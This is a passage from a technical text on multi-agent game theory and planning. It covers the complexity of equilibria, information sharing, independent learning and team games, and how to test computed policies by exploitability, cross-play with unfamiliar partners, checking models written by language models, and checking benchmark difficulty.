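In a one-step team game, a planner can find the best joint action by reading the payoff table once. A Nash equilibrium is harder to find because each agent's probabilities depend on the other's rewards. If agent 1 earned 8 instead of 7 for grabbing from a sharer, agent 2 would have to share with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, while agent 1's probability would not change. If the planner knew which actions each agent plays with positive probability, it could get the probabilities from linear equations. But with two agents and 20 actions each, there are about a trillion pairs of action sets to try.

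Complexity theorists cannot describe this difficulty with NP-completeness, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. They instead use PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution for the same reason as the following one. A network has exponentially many nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program returns any node's neighbours. Given a node with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist, because the path from the given node cannot go on forever or loop back. Following the path can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

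Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with four players. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), two groups independently extended the proof to three players, and the two-player case followed. The proof relies on the fact that one agent's rewards determine the other's probabilities. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes it as building a game in which every equilibrium simulates a circuit, gate by gate.

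Allowing approximate equilibria makes the problem only a little easier. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) notes that it stays PPAD-hard if the allowed error shrinks as any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions. If the allowed error is constant, the problem can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, because some approximate equilibrium uses only a short list of actions for each agent, and a planner can try all the short lists. Rubinstein proved that, under a standard assumption, no method is much faster if the constant is small.

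A one-step POSG is an ordinary matrix game, so POSGs are at least as hard to solve as matrix games. Garrido-Merchán also cites a stronger result for games where two players take turns and both see the state. Finding an approximate equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the state is PPAD-hard, even for a constant error and discount factor. Unrolling the game into a tree doesn't avoid the difficulty. The sequence form from the last section keeps the description small, but the equilibrium conditions are no longer a linear program, and Lemke's algorithm, the standard way to solve them, can take exponential time.

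### What correlation makes easier

In a one-step game, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions. For the treasure game, let p(SG) be the probability that the device tells agent 1 to share and agent 2 to grab, and so on. Agent 1 obeys if

2p(SG) ≥ p(SS) and p(GS) ≥ 2p(GG),

and agent 2's conditions mirror these. A linear program that maximises the total reward finds p(SS) = 1/2 and p(SG) = p(GS) = 1/4, which gives each agent 5.25. Self-play can also reach a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every player uses regret matching, the rule behind CFR, the record of their joint actions approaches one, whatever the rewards. The players' separate averages need not approach a Nash equilibrium.

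Finding the *best* correlated equilibrium is often much harder than finding one of them:

| Game | One correlated equilibrium | The best one |
|---|---|---|
| One step, full payoff table | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two-player tree with hidden information | Polynomial time | NP-hard, but polynomial without chance moves |
| Visible state, no fixed end, actions depend only on the state | PPAD-hard | NP-hard |

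The third row changes if policies can depend on the past. Gan and Majumdar compute, for each state, the set of rewards that agents could get from there under some correlated equilibrium. Their method starts with sets that are too large and shrinks them until they almost stop changing. The resulting equilibrium is within ε of the best, and no agent can gain more than δ by disobeying. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in (1/(εδ(1 − γ)))ⁿ⁺¹ for n agents with discount factor γ. With ε = δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is 10⁹ for two agents and 10¹⁸ for five. If δ must be 0, even getting within a constant factor of the best value is NP-hard. Gan and Majumdar assume that after each step all agents learn everything that happened, so their method does not cover general POSGs, where agents have private histories. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) proposes a learning method for games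 where agents have only local observations. It steers them towards correlated equilibria in which no agent could do better without another doing worse.

Gan and Majumdar also show why a planner cannot simply cut off the distant future. Suppose two agents each cooperate or defect at every step, and the game ends as soon as either defects. Both earn 1 when they cooperate, a lone defector earns 2 and its victim 0, and two defectors earn 0.5 each. With a discount factor of 2/3, cooperating forever gives each agent a total of 3, more than the 2 it would get by defecting. But if the game has a known last step, both agents defect there. Cooperating one step earlier then gives at most 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1.33, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. Any finite horizon therefore removes the cooperative equilibrium in this game, whereas a long enough one gives a good approximation for a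 team.

### How pruning deletes equilibria

The 2004 dynamic programming algorithm described in the section on optimal team policies also works for agents with different rewards. It removes a policy tree if a lottery over the agent's other trees does at least as well in every case. Bernstein and colleagues prove that this has the same effect as eliminating *very weakly dominated* strategies from the game's full payoff table, without writing out the table. An equilibrium among the agents' remaining trees is also an equilibrium of the full game, but the algorithm doesn't choose one. That requires solving a matrix game like the ones above.

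Removing very weakly dominated strategies can lose some equilibria. Suppose agent 1 gets the same reward whether or not it holds the door for agent 2, while agent 2 gets 10 if agent 1 holds it and 0 otherwise. Each of agent 1's actions very weakly dominates the other, so the planner removes whichever it tests first. If it removes "hold the door", it loses every equilibrium in which agent 2 gets a positive reward. This cannot happen in a team problem, because the agents share the same reward, so actions that tie for one agent tie for all.

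Removing only policies that are strictly worse would not solve the problem. Suppose agent 1 decides whether to enter the treasure room, and agent 2, who is already inside, then shares or fights:

| | Agent 2 shares | Agent 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 entered | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 stayed out | 2, 8 | 2, 7 |

In one equilibrium, agent 2 plans to fight only if agent 1 enters, so agent 1 stays out. Agent 2 never has to fight, so the plan does not lower its payoff. But the algorithm works backwards from the last step, where fighting is strictly worse for agent 2 in both rows, so it removes fighting and thereby eliminates this equilibrium. Game theorists call such a plan an incredible threat, and many would welcome its removal, even though the plan is not strictly worse over the whole game. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether dynamic programming can be limited to removing strictly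 or weakly dominated policies.

### Sharing information

If agents share most of what they learn, a planner can work backwards over their common information, using one coordinator per agent when rewards differ. Sang and Maheshwari show that each equilibrium of the coordinators' game corresponds to an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. Liu and Zhang build an algorithm on this idea and bound its running time. Starting from the last step, the algorithm solves a one-step game for each possible state of the common information, with the players choosing prescriptions. It computes a Nash equilibrium if the game is zero-sum or a team problem, and a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium otherwise.

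The running time grows with the number of possible values of the common information and of the private information. If agents never forget, the product of these two numbers is at least (|A||O|)ʰ⁻¹ at step h, where A and O are the sets of joint actions and joint observations. For the tiger problem with the slow radio, that is 36⁹, or about 10¹⁴, at step ten. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the recent common information, which is enough under two assumptions.

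The first assumption is that the agents share information in one of five ways. Three of these are sharing everything at once, sharing everything one step late, and sharing at once in one direction but one step late in the other. The other two allow longer delays, but only if one agent or no agent controls the state. In all five, the belief based on common information does not depend on the agents' strategies.

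The second assumption, called *γ-observability*, is that the agents' pooled observations reveal enough about the state. If b and b′ are two beliefs about the state, and Oᵀb and Oᵀb′ are the distributions of observations that they predict, then

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In a version of the tiger problem where the sounds are always informative, a tiger on the left and a tiger on the right give distributions that differ by 1.4, while the beliefs differ by 2, so γ = 0.7. The original tiger problem fails the test, because the sounds right after a door opens are the same wherever the tiger is.

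Liu and Zhang prove that under only one of the two assumptions, finding even an approximate equilibrium of any of the three kinds is PSPACE-hard. If teammates share everything but their observations reveal little about the state, they face an ordinary POMDP. If the observations reveal a lot but the agents do not share them, one agent may see the whole state while the agent that has to act sees almost nothing.

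With both assumptions, the running time and the amount of sampled play needed to learn an equilibrium are quasi-polynomial, with a bound of about

(|A||O|)^(Cγ⁻⁴ log(|S|H|O|/(γε))),

where H is the horizon, ε is the error and C is a constant. For the ten-step tiger variant with ε = 0.1 and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is more than 10⁴⁵ even if C is 1, far worse than the 10¹⁴ cases above. The bound becomes smaller than the exact count only after about 35 steps. It shows that the difficulty grows more slowly than exponentially, but it is no guide to running times on small games.

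For a team, the algorithm guarantees an equilibrium, but it may be a poor one. Finding the best pair of prescriptions at a single step is NP-hard even with two agents. Liu and Zhang avoid this difficulty when the teammates' private information is nested (one of them knows everything the other knows), when the problem splits into separate parts, or when only one agent affects the state at each step.

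### Learning without communication

The treasure game is a potential game. When one agent switches actions alone, the potential changes by the amount that agent gains. The potential is 0 if both share, 1 if one grabs and −1 if both grab. For example, if agent 2 shares, agent 1 gains 1 by grabbing. If agent 2 grabs, agent 1 loses 2 by grabbing too. Each time an agent improves its own reward, the potential rises, so a series of such improvements must end at a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium may be worse for the group than the starting point. Starting from "both share", the first improvement lowers the total reward from 12 to 9. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) leaves potential games out of its classification because the potential guarantees a solution.

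Agents in a potential game can therefore improve their policies separately. Yang and Doan's fixed-memory method for such games still uses a shared memory. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) presents a method that needs no communication. It assumes that each agent's state and observations depend only on its own actions, so the agents affect each other only through their rewards, as when transmitters share a radio channel.

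Each agent bases its policy on its last m observations and actions, and repeats these steps:

1. Play a batch of games with the current policy, choosing random actions now and then.
2. Estimate how often each window leads to each other window, and the average reward after each action.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the action that looks best after each window.
4. Move the policy part of the way towards those actions.

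All agents change their policies simultaneously, so taking only part of each step keeps them from going round in circles. The analysis also needs filter stability, so that old information fades. If the gap between two beliefs shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ at each step, an equilibrium among window policies leaves any agent at most

8H²(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹

to gain by using its full history. With 1 − ρ = 0.57, as in the example of the moving tiger, and a horizon of 100, a window of 19 steps limits the gain to about 3 out of a possible 100. But with three actions and two observations, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ such windows, so the guarantee is far from practical here.

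The two results cover different games, because filter stability tends to favour noisy observations and γ-observability requires informative ones. Unlike in Liu and Zhang's method, the running time and the number of sampled games in independent learning do not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Jordan and Kamgarpour also assume that every observation is possible in every state, and that the learning agents visit the situations that matter to a best response often enough. They guarantee that at least one of the joint policies produced during learning is an approximate equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. In their simulations of a shared channel and a navigation task, the policies converged, and longer windows gave better approximations.

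### Planning with sampled states

If the state includes continuous positions and speeds, a planner can't list every state. Single-agent planners often represent a belief with a few hundred sampled states, called particles. This is difficult in a game, because an agent's belief depends on the other agents' policies, which the planner has not found yet.

Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, solve this by attaching beliefs to joint histories. Given all the agents' actions and observations, the belief about the state doesn't depend on the policies that chose those actions. If both tiger agents listen and hear "left", the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. If they hear different sounds, the probability is 0.5. Agent 1, who knows only that it heard "left", can't tell these two cases apart, so they belong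 to the same information set. Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives agent 1 a belief of 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The partner's policy affects only the weights, which a method such as CFR can adjust as it improves the policies.

The planner approximates the belief at each joint history with particles. Suppose it has three particles, two with the tiger on the left and one with the tiger on the right. After both agents hear "left", the planner multiplies their weights by 0.7225, 0.7225 and 0.0225, which puts the probability of a tiger on the left at 0.985 instead of the exact 0.97. More particles reduce the error, and the number needed does not depend directly on the number of states. The tree of joint histories still grows exponentially with the horizon, by up to 36 branches per step in the tiger problem.

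The error bounds hold for games with any rewards, but Becker and Sunberg tested a form of CFR for zero-sum games. This algorithm found effective strategies in a game of tag on a continuous space. When interests are mixed, finding an equilibrium of the sampled tree still requires a separate method, and the hardness results above apply to that step.

### Planning for one agent with nested beliefs

A designer often controls only one agent and cannot assume that the others will play a particular equilibrium. An interactive POMDP describes what that agent should do, given what it believes about the others. Sonu and colleagues define it level by level:

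- A level-0 agent has a belief about the physical state only, and treats everyone else as part of the environment.
- A level-1 agent has a belief about the state and the other agents' level-0 models. A model consists of an agent's belief and its *frame*, meaning its actions, observations and rewards.
- A level-l agent has a belief about the state and the others' models at level l − 1.

Models can also be simple rules or small state machines that involve no reasoning. After one round of listening in the tiger problem, a level-1 agent has a belief over the same four cases as in Nair and colleagues' method, but it must work out its partner's policy from the partner's model.

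With N other agents and |M| possible models of each, there are |S| × |M|ᴺ interactive states. The protest problem, with 27 states and ten models of each of four other agents, has 270,000. If the models are independent of each other once the state is known, a belief needs only 27 + 4 × 27 × 10 = 1,107 numbers. Nesting adds further computation. To plan at level l, the agent has to solve the models at level l − 1, which requires solving those at level l − 2, and so on. With M models of a single partner at each level, this can mean Mˡ planning problems, so ten models lead to ten problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Before methods that used anonymity, this approach could handle at most about five agents well.

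The nesting also has to stop at some level, and the answer can depend on which. In the treasure game, suppose a level-0 agent shares or grabs at random. A level-1 agent then shares, because that earns 4 instead of 3.5. A level-2 agent expects its partner to share, so it grabs. A level-3 agent expects its partner to grab, so it shares, and the answer alternates with each further level. Two level-2 agents would both grab and earn nothing, because each assumes the other is level-1. Becker and Sunberg add that a POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so nested planning can never produce an equilibrium that requires randomising, such as sharing with probability 2/3. The approach makes most sense when there is evidence about how other agents reason, as there may be with people or known programs.

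Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, avoids nested beliefs by learning how an opponent reacts. The opponent may adapt, but only to the learner's last few policies, and small changes in those policies must lead to small changes in its behaviour. For example, if the opponent in the treasure game copies what the learner did in the previous game, a learner that always grabs earns 0. Ordinary regret compares this with sharing against the same grabbing opponent, which earns 2. Policy regret compares it with always sharing, which would have led the opponent to share too and earned 6. Arora proves that total policy regret over T games need only grow about as fast as √T, so average regret per game falls towards zero, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The guarantee also requires the learner's observations to be informative enough to reveal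 how the world works.

### Team against team

When two teams compete in a zero-sum game, the methods of the last section work if teammates can talk privately, because each team then acts as one player. Without communication, a single controller making all of a team's decisions would have to forget information. In a card game, it would use the first member's hand to choose that member's action, then choose for the second member as if it had never seen the first hand. The team therefore lacks perfect recall, even though each member has it. The sequence form and Kuhn's theorem both rely on perfect recall. Garrido-Merchán notes that without it, deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard in the size of the game tree.

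Because Kuhn's theorem no longer applies, it matters how teammates randomise. Suppose two guards each choose one of two doors, and an intruder picks a door without seeing their choice. The guards win if they are both at the door the intruder didn't pick. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they win with probability 1/4. If they agree before the game to follow a single toss, they win with probability 1/2. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Team Belief DAG*, study both cases. In a *team max-min equilibrium*, teammates randomise independently. A *correlated team max-min equilibrium* lets them draw a joint plan beforehand, which the other side doesn't see, and requires no communication during play.

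Drawing a joint plan also makes the computation easier when two teams compete. Zhang and colleagues prove that the correlated version is then complete for a lower complexity class than the version with separate coins, although both are harder than NP if the classes differ as expected. If a team faces a single opponent with perfect recall, both versions are NP-complete. These results are in terms of the size of the game tree, while the earlier NEXP result for competing teams is in terms of the size of the model.

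The *team belief DAG* (directed acyclic graph) replaces the forgetful controller with one that sees only what the whole team knows. It works much like the coordinator for teams that share information, but on a game tree. Suppose players 1 and 2 are a team in three-player Kuhn poker with three cards. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with the set of positions the team might be in. After the deal, this contains all six deals.
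2. List the controller's possible rules, which give an action for each thing the acting player might know. Player 1 can hold any of three cards and either bet or check, so there are 2³ = 8 rules.
3. Apply a rule and split the resulting positions by what the whole team can then tell apart. If player 1 bets only with the king, two deals remain possible after a bet and four after a check.
4. Repeat for each new set until the game ends, and store each set only once, even if several sequences of rules lead to it.

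Storing repeated sets only once turns the tree into a graph, which can be exponentially smaller. A version of CFR runs directly on this graph because the controller always knows its position and never has to forget anything.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a linear program from earlier work and with a method that adds one joint plan at a time, a little like double oracle. The table shows the time each took on games in which two players team up against a third. The first and last aimed for an error of 0.01% of the range of payoffs:

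| Game | Endings | Nodes in the team's graph | Team belief DAG | Linear program | Adding plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 1,560 | 54,255 | 0.12 s | 1.2 s | 0.14 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 4,368 | 1,783,926 | 32 s | 3 min 23 s | 0.32 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 17,160 | – | Out of memory | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 775,148 | 2,911,352 | 25 s | 2 min 26 s | Over 6 h |
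| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 262,080 | 4,043,377 | 1 min 28 s | 8 min 29 s | 3 h 19 min |

The graph grows exponentially with the amount of information that teammates hide from each other, so two more cards in Kuhn poker multiply its size by 33. Long betting sequences add much less, because everyone sees the bets. With only two ranks and three suits, the Leduc game has a manageable graph despite having more than 700,000 endings. Adding plans one at a time avoids this exponential growth, but each new plan requires solving an integer program, which takes a hard-to-predict amount of time.

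The graph also works with larger teams on both sides. In six-player liar's dice with two-sided dice, Zhang and colleagues solved the three-against-three game in about four seconds. The first team's value was 0.07 in that game, 0.27 with four players against two, and 0.33 with five against one.

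## Testing a computed policy

A solver returns a joint policy and usually a value. That value holds only for the opponents, partners and model that the solver assumed. A careful test therefore checks the value first, then changes the opponent, the partner and the model in turn. The benchmark also needs testing, because a high score on an easy problem is weak evidence that a method works well.

### Measuring the value

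If each agent has a small memory, a program can compute the value exactly by following probabilities forward. Let μ(s, m) be the probability that the state is s and the agents' memories are m at some step. The next distribution is

μ′(s′, m′) = Σ μ(s, m) P(s′, o | s, a),

where a is the joint action at memories m, and the sum runs over the cases in which observations o change the memories to m′. At each step, the program adds Σ μ(s, m) R(s, a) to the total. For the six-node tiger controllers in the section on good team policies, μ has 72 entries, so evaluating 100 steps takes a fraction of a second. Koops and colleagues also checked the values of their policies with a separate code base, which protects against a bug that corrupts both the policy and its reported value.

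Larger models require simulation. Estimating the average total reward to within ε with 95% confidence takes about (1.96σ/ε)² independent games, where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. The three-step tiger plan has a value of 5.19 and a σ of about 24.5, so estimating its value to within 1 takes about 2,300 games, and to within 0.1 about 230,000. Small samples are misleading because large losses are rare. The team loses 100 or more at the last step in 4.4% of games, so 41% of batches of 20 games contain no such loss. Those batches average about 10.2, nearly twice the true value.

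Picking the best of several policies by simulation adds another error, because the winner's estimated value tends to be too high. Suppose five policies all have a true value of 5.19, and a tester estimates each from 100 games. The highest of the five estimates will be about 8.0 on average, so the tester needs new games to estimate the winner's value.

For wins and losses, the 95% margin of error after n games is at most 0.98/√n. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used 2,400 games for each comparison, which gives a margin of 0.02. The formula assumes independent games, but games from the same random seed may have correlated results, so Aguilar Martín also treated each of 20 seeds as a single data point. The difference between two programs was 0.091, with an interval from 0.065 to 0.117, and ranged from 0 to 0.19 across seeds.

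An upper bound then limits how much a better policy could gain. For a 50-step grid problem, Koops and colleagues list a best known policy with a value of 40.5 and an upper bound of 47.2. Part of the 6.7 gap may come from a loose bound and part from a suboptimal policy, and we can't tell how much comes from each using these two values alone. Other evidence sometimes helps. On the 50-step tiger problem, where their bound is 101.3, their policy earns 3.9 less than a team can get by repeating known optimal plans, so at least 3.9 of the gap comes from the policy.

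A policy's value as a percentage of the upper bound is less informative, because it depends on where the reward scale puts zero. The best known policy for the 100-step tiger problem earns 170.9 against a bound of 206.4, or 83%. Adding 2 to every reward would raise this to 91% without changing any decision.

### Measuring exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy can earn the game's value against one opponent and lose badly to another. If the game tree is small enough, a program can find the exact best response to the policy by working backwards through the tree. At each of the opponent's information sets, the program weights each possibility for the hidden cards by the probability that chance and the fixed policy lead to it, then chooses the action with the highest average payoff.

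Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium policy from the section on zero-sum games but never bluffs with a jack. Player 1's best response is to bet the king, which contributes 7/18 of a chip to player 1's average winnings per hand. With the queen, player 1 checks and folds to any bet, because only a king would bet. This contributes 0 instead of −2/18. The jack contributes −6/18 as before. Player 1 wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, so player 2's policy has an exploitability of 1/9.

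Games against an equilibrium player would not reveal this flaw, because player 2 then loses one chip on average with a jack after a check, whether it bluffs or not.

If the value of the game is unknown, a tester can compute a best response to each player's policy and add up the two exploitabilities. The unknown value cancels:

(v − worst result of policy 1) + (best result against policy 2 − v).

Some authors report this sum and others report half of it. In Leduc poker, Aguilar Martín ran CFR+ for 1,000 rounds and reached a sum of 0.084 chips, or 0.042 when halved. For games with mixed interests, the equivalent test is how much each agent could gain by deviating alone.

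Exact best responses soon take too much computation, as they did for the ten-step games in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*. The only exploitability the paper reports for those games is 0.06, for the CFR+ policy in matching pennies. The value an algorithm returns is a poor substitute for exploitability. In the four-step pursuit–evasion game, both versions of the algorithm returned a value of 0.00, although one policy was exploitable by 95 and the other by 6.

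The usual alternative is to fix the policy and train an opponent against it. No opponent can do better than a best response, so the amount the trained opponent wins above the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. If the opponent wins no more than that value, the policy may be safe, or the training may have missed a weakness. A player 1 who always bets against the poker player above loses 2/18 of a chip per hand, which is worse than the value of the game, so a tester who tried only that opponent would find no weakness.

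A tester can check the training method on a policy with a known flaw, such as never bluffing. Training several times with different methods also helps, and the tester should report the largest gain.

### Playing with unfamiliar partners

A team policy has no opponent to exploit it, but it may depend on partners following the same plan. For example, the seven-step tiger problem has at least two optimal plans. In one, the agents follow the best three-step plan and then the best four-step plan, in which they listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds agree. In the other, they follow the four-step plan first. Both are worth 5.19 + 4.80 = 9.99.

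If agent 1 follows the first plan and agent 2 follows the second, the team's expected reward is −8.40. Agent 1 often opens a door alone at the third step, which resets the game. Agent 2 does not notice and may open a door at the fourth step based on uninformative sounds. Both plans pass every test of value, and neither agent acting alone could improve either one.

*Cross-play* measures this problem by pairing policies from separate runs. For two joint policies π₁ and π₂, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score as

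XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [J(agent 1 from π₁, agent 2 from π₂) + J(agent 1 from π₂, agent 2 from π₁)],

where J is the expected total reward. The score of a policy paired with itself is its *self-play* score. The two tiger plans have a self-play score of 9.99 and a cross-play score of −8.40. Both numbers matter, because agents that always listen have no gap between the two scores but earn only −14.

In Hanabi, players rely on a limited number of hints about their own hidden cards, and the highest score is 25. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested two-player policies with four kinds of partner:

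| Policy | Itself | Same method, separate run | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
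| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy. The second and third rows show that agents from separate runs of one method can coordinate with each other and still coordinate poorly with other partners. The bot in the last column follows conventions that human players have written down, and it scores 21.1 when paired with itself.

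Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, wrote the programs in the table. In each run, the agent had two hours to write a program and improve it through self-play. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program with. Separate runs had differently worded prompts and no access to each other's work. The programs scored lower in self-play than the neural networks, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of coding beliefs that depend on long histories. For the last row, they trained a network through self-play with an added reward for matching the program's moves. This network beat every other method with both kinds of bot.

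The gains were larger on one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which the players have to settle on a convention during play. Policies from ordinary self-play averaged 145 with themselves and −81 with policies from other runs, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172 in the same two tests. Programs by different language models also worked well together, though weaker models did worse. Shared training data may help by leading two copies of a model to the same convention. Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six layouts, and the programs also stayed compatible on two newly designed ones.

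Different models can still interpret the same message differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game in which Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two of its partner's cards were 1s. One was playable, and the other was a useless duplicate that an earlier hint had marked. Gemini expected GPT 5.2 to play the newly marked card. GPT 5.2 assumed that both cards were playable, chose the duplicate, and lost the team's only life, leaving a final score of 0.

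Pairing every run with every other makes the results look more certain than they are, because one bad run affects many pairs. Eight runs give 28 pairs, but at most four pairs with no run in common. Wolski and colleagues computed their confidence intervals from only such independent pairs. They also tested whether different seeds can substitute for different programmers. They trained 22 versions of Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices between symmetric options, with eight seeds each on the cooperative card game Yokai. After they discarded 11 versions with low self-play scores, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so coding details made no measurable difference.

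This supports the usual shortcut for one method on one game. It does not cover partners built by another method, as the Hanabi scores show. Other-Play would not prevent the clash between the two tiger plans either, because the plans differ in timing and are not relabelled copies of each other.

### Models that predict well but lead to bad play

All these tests can miss errors in the model if they use the same model that produced the policy. A first check is to change the model's numbers slightly and recompute the policy's value. The three-step tiger plan is worth 5.19 if each agent hears correctly 85% of the time, −0.11 at 80%, and −6.12 at 75%, which is slightly less than always listening.

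A missing rule is harder to find. Aguilar Martín studied model programs written by language models. The usual test accepts a program if it correctly predicts every move in a sample of random games. The main experiment used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

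To isolate the effect of the rule, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that left it out. Such a program can pass the test with 100% accuracy, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner visited. The planner then played against an identical planner that had the correct rules:

| Model used by the planner | Win rate, with draws as half | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
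| Correct rules | 0.495 | 0.475–0.515 |
| Missing the rule | 0.404 | 0.384–0.424 |

Each row covers 2,400 games. The result also held for programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from incomplete rules. Nine of 20 passed the test, in each case because the missing rule decided no game in the sample, and these nine lowered the planner's win rate by 0.154. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and lowered the win rate by only 0.024.

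If a rule affects a random game with probability r, a sample of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Here, a sample of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time, and a sample of 200 misses it 0.6% of the time. Larger samples help to detect the error, but the language models failed to add the rule in all 12 attempts, even when the feedback showed the correct results of the affected games. When the written rules included it, the models coded it correctly at once.

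Hidden information is another source of errors. In Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín built to test for them, each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. The players take turns for eight rounds, and each must choose the one safe action for its type or lose immediately. Afterwards, each guesses the other's type, which the earlier moves have revealed. If both players move at random, they reach the guessing stage in one of 65,536 games on average.

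The test program was correct except that it reversed the opponent's type at that last stage. It passed 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games without a mismatch, but a planner using it lost all 1,200 of its games. With the correct program, the planner would have drawn them all. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner exposed the error with four mismatches. Beacon is an artificial worst case, but it shows why the test games should include the situations that good play reaches.

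Checking only the moves can't detect errors in what the players see. Aguilar Martín asked a language model to program noughts and crosses with a hidden centre square, but didn't tell it which square was hidden. The program predicted every move correctly but gave players the right observation only 2% of the time. The most direct test is therefore to play complete games under the true rules against the same planner using a correct model.

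### Checking that the benchmark is hard enough

In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, agents that remembered only their latest observation and the step number came close to the best known 100-step values on box pushing and the Mars rover problem, two of the largest standard team problems. On the tiger problem, they earned almost 300 less than the best known policy.

This is because the observations in the two larger problems already contain most of what an agent needs. A Mars rover sees which site it is at and whether anyone has already done an experiment there, so it has little to remember. In box pushing, the step number keeps the robots coordinated, and the policy can recover from some failures. If one robot fails to move forward at the first step, it turns towards its small box and pushes that instead. This earns less than pushing the large box with its partner, but it resets the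 game.

The upper bounds confirm that memory can add little. No policy can earn more than 265.7 on the Mars problem, and agents without memory earn 252.6, so memory could add at most 13.1 points. Without such a bound, a tie between agents with and without memory might only mean that training failed to use the memory.

Benchmarks for learning algorithms have a similar problem. Abel and Storkey (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, found that policies without memory matched those with memory in more than half of the scenarios they tested. Agents often coordinated by synchronizing their actions, which is fragile. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports related weaknesses in Hanabi and in two simulated control and combat benchmarks. It recommends problems in which agents must act on what they observe and use memory to reason about each other.

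A designer can test for these demands by taking something away from the agents and measuring the loss:

- **Observations.** A fixed schedule of actions should do badly. In the tiger problem, the best fixed schedule is to listen at every step, which always loses points.
- **Memory.** Agents that remember only their latest observation should do much worse than agents with more memory, as they do in the 100-step tiger problem.
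- **Private information.** Agents that can share their observations should do much better than agents that can't, as they do in the tiger problem. If sharing made no difference, the problem would not test decentralised decisions.

A test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners also needs several good plans that are incompatible with each other, as the seven-step tiger problem has. The tiger problem meets all these requirements, but it has only two states, so it can't test whether a method works on a large model.
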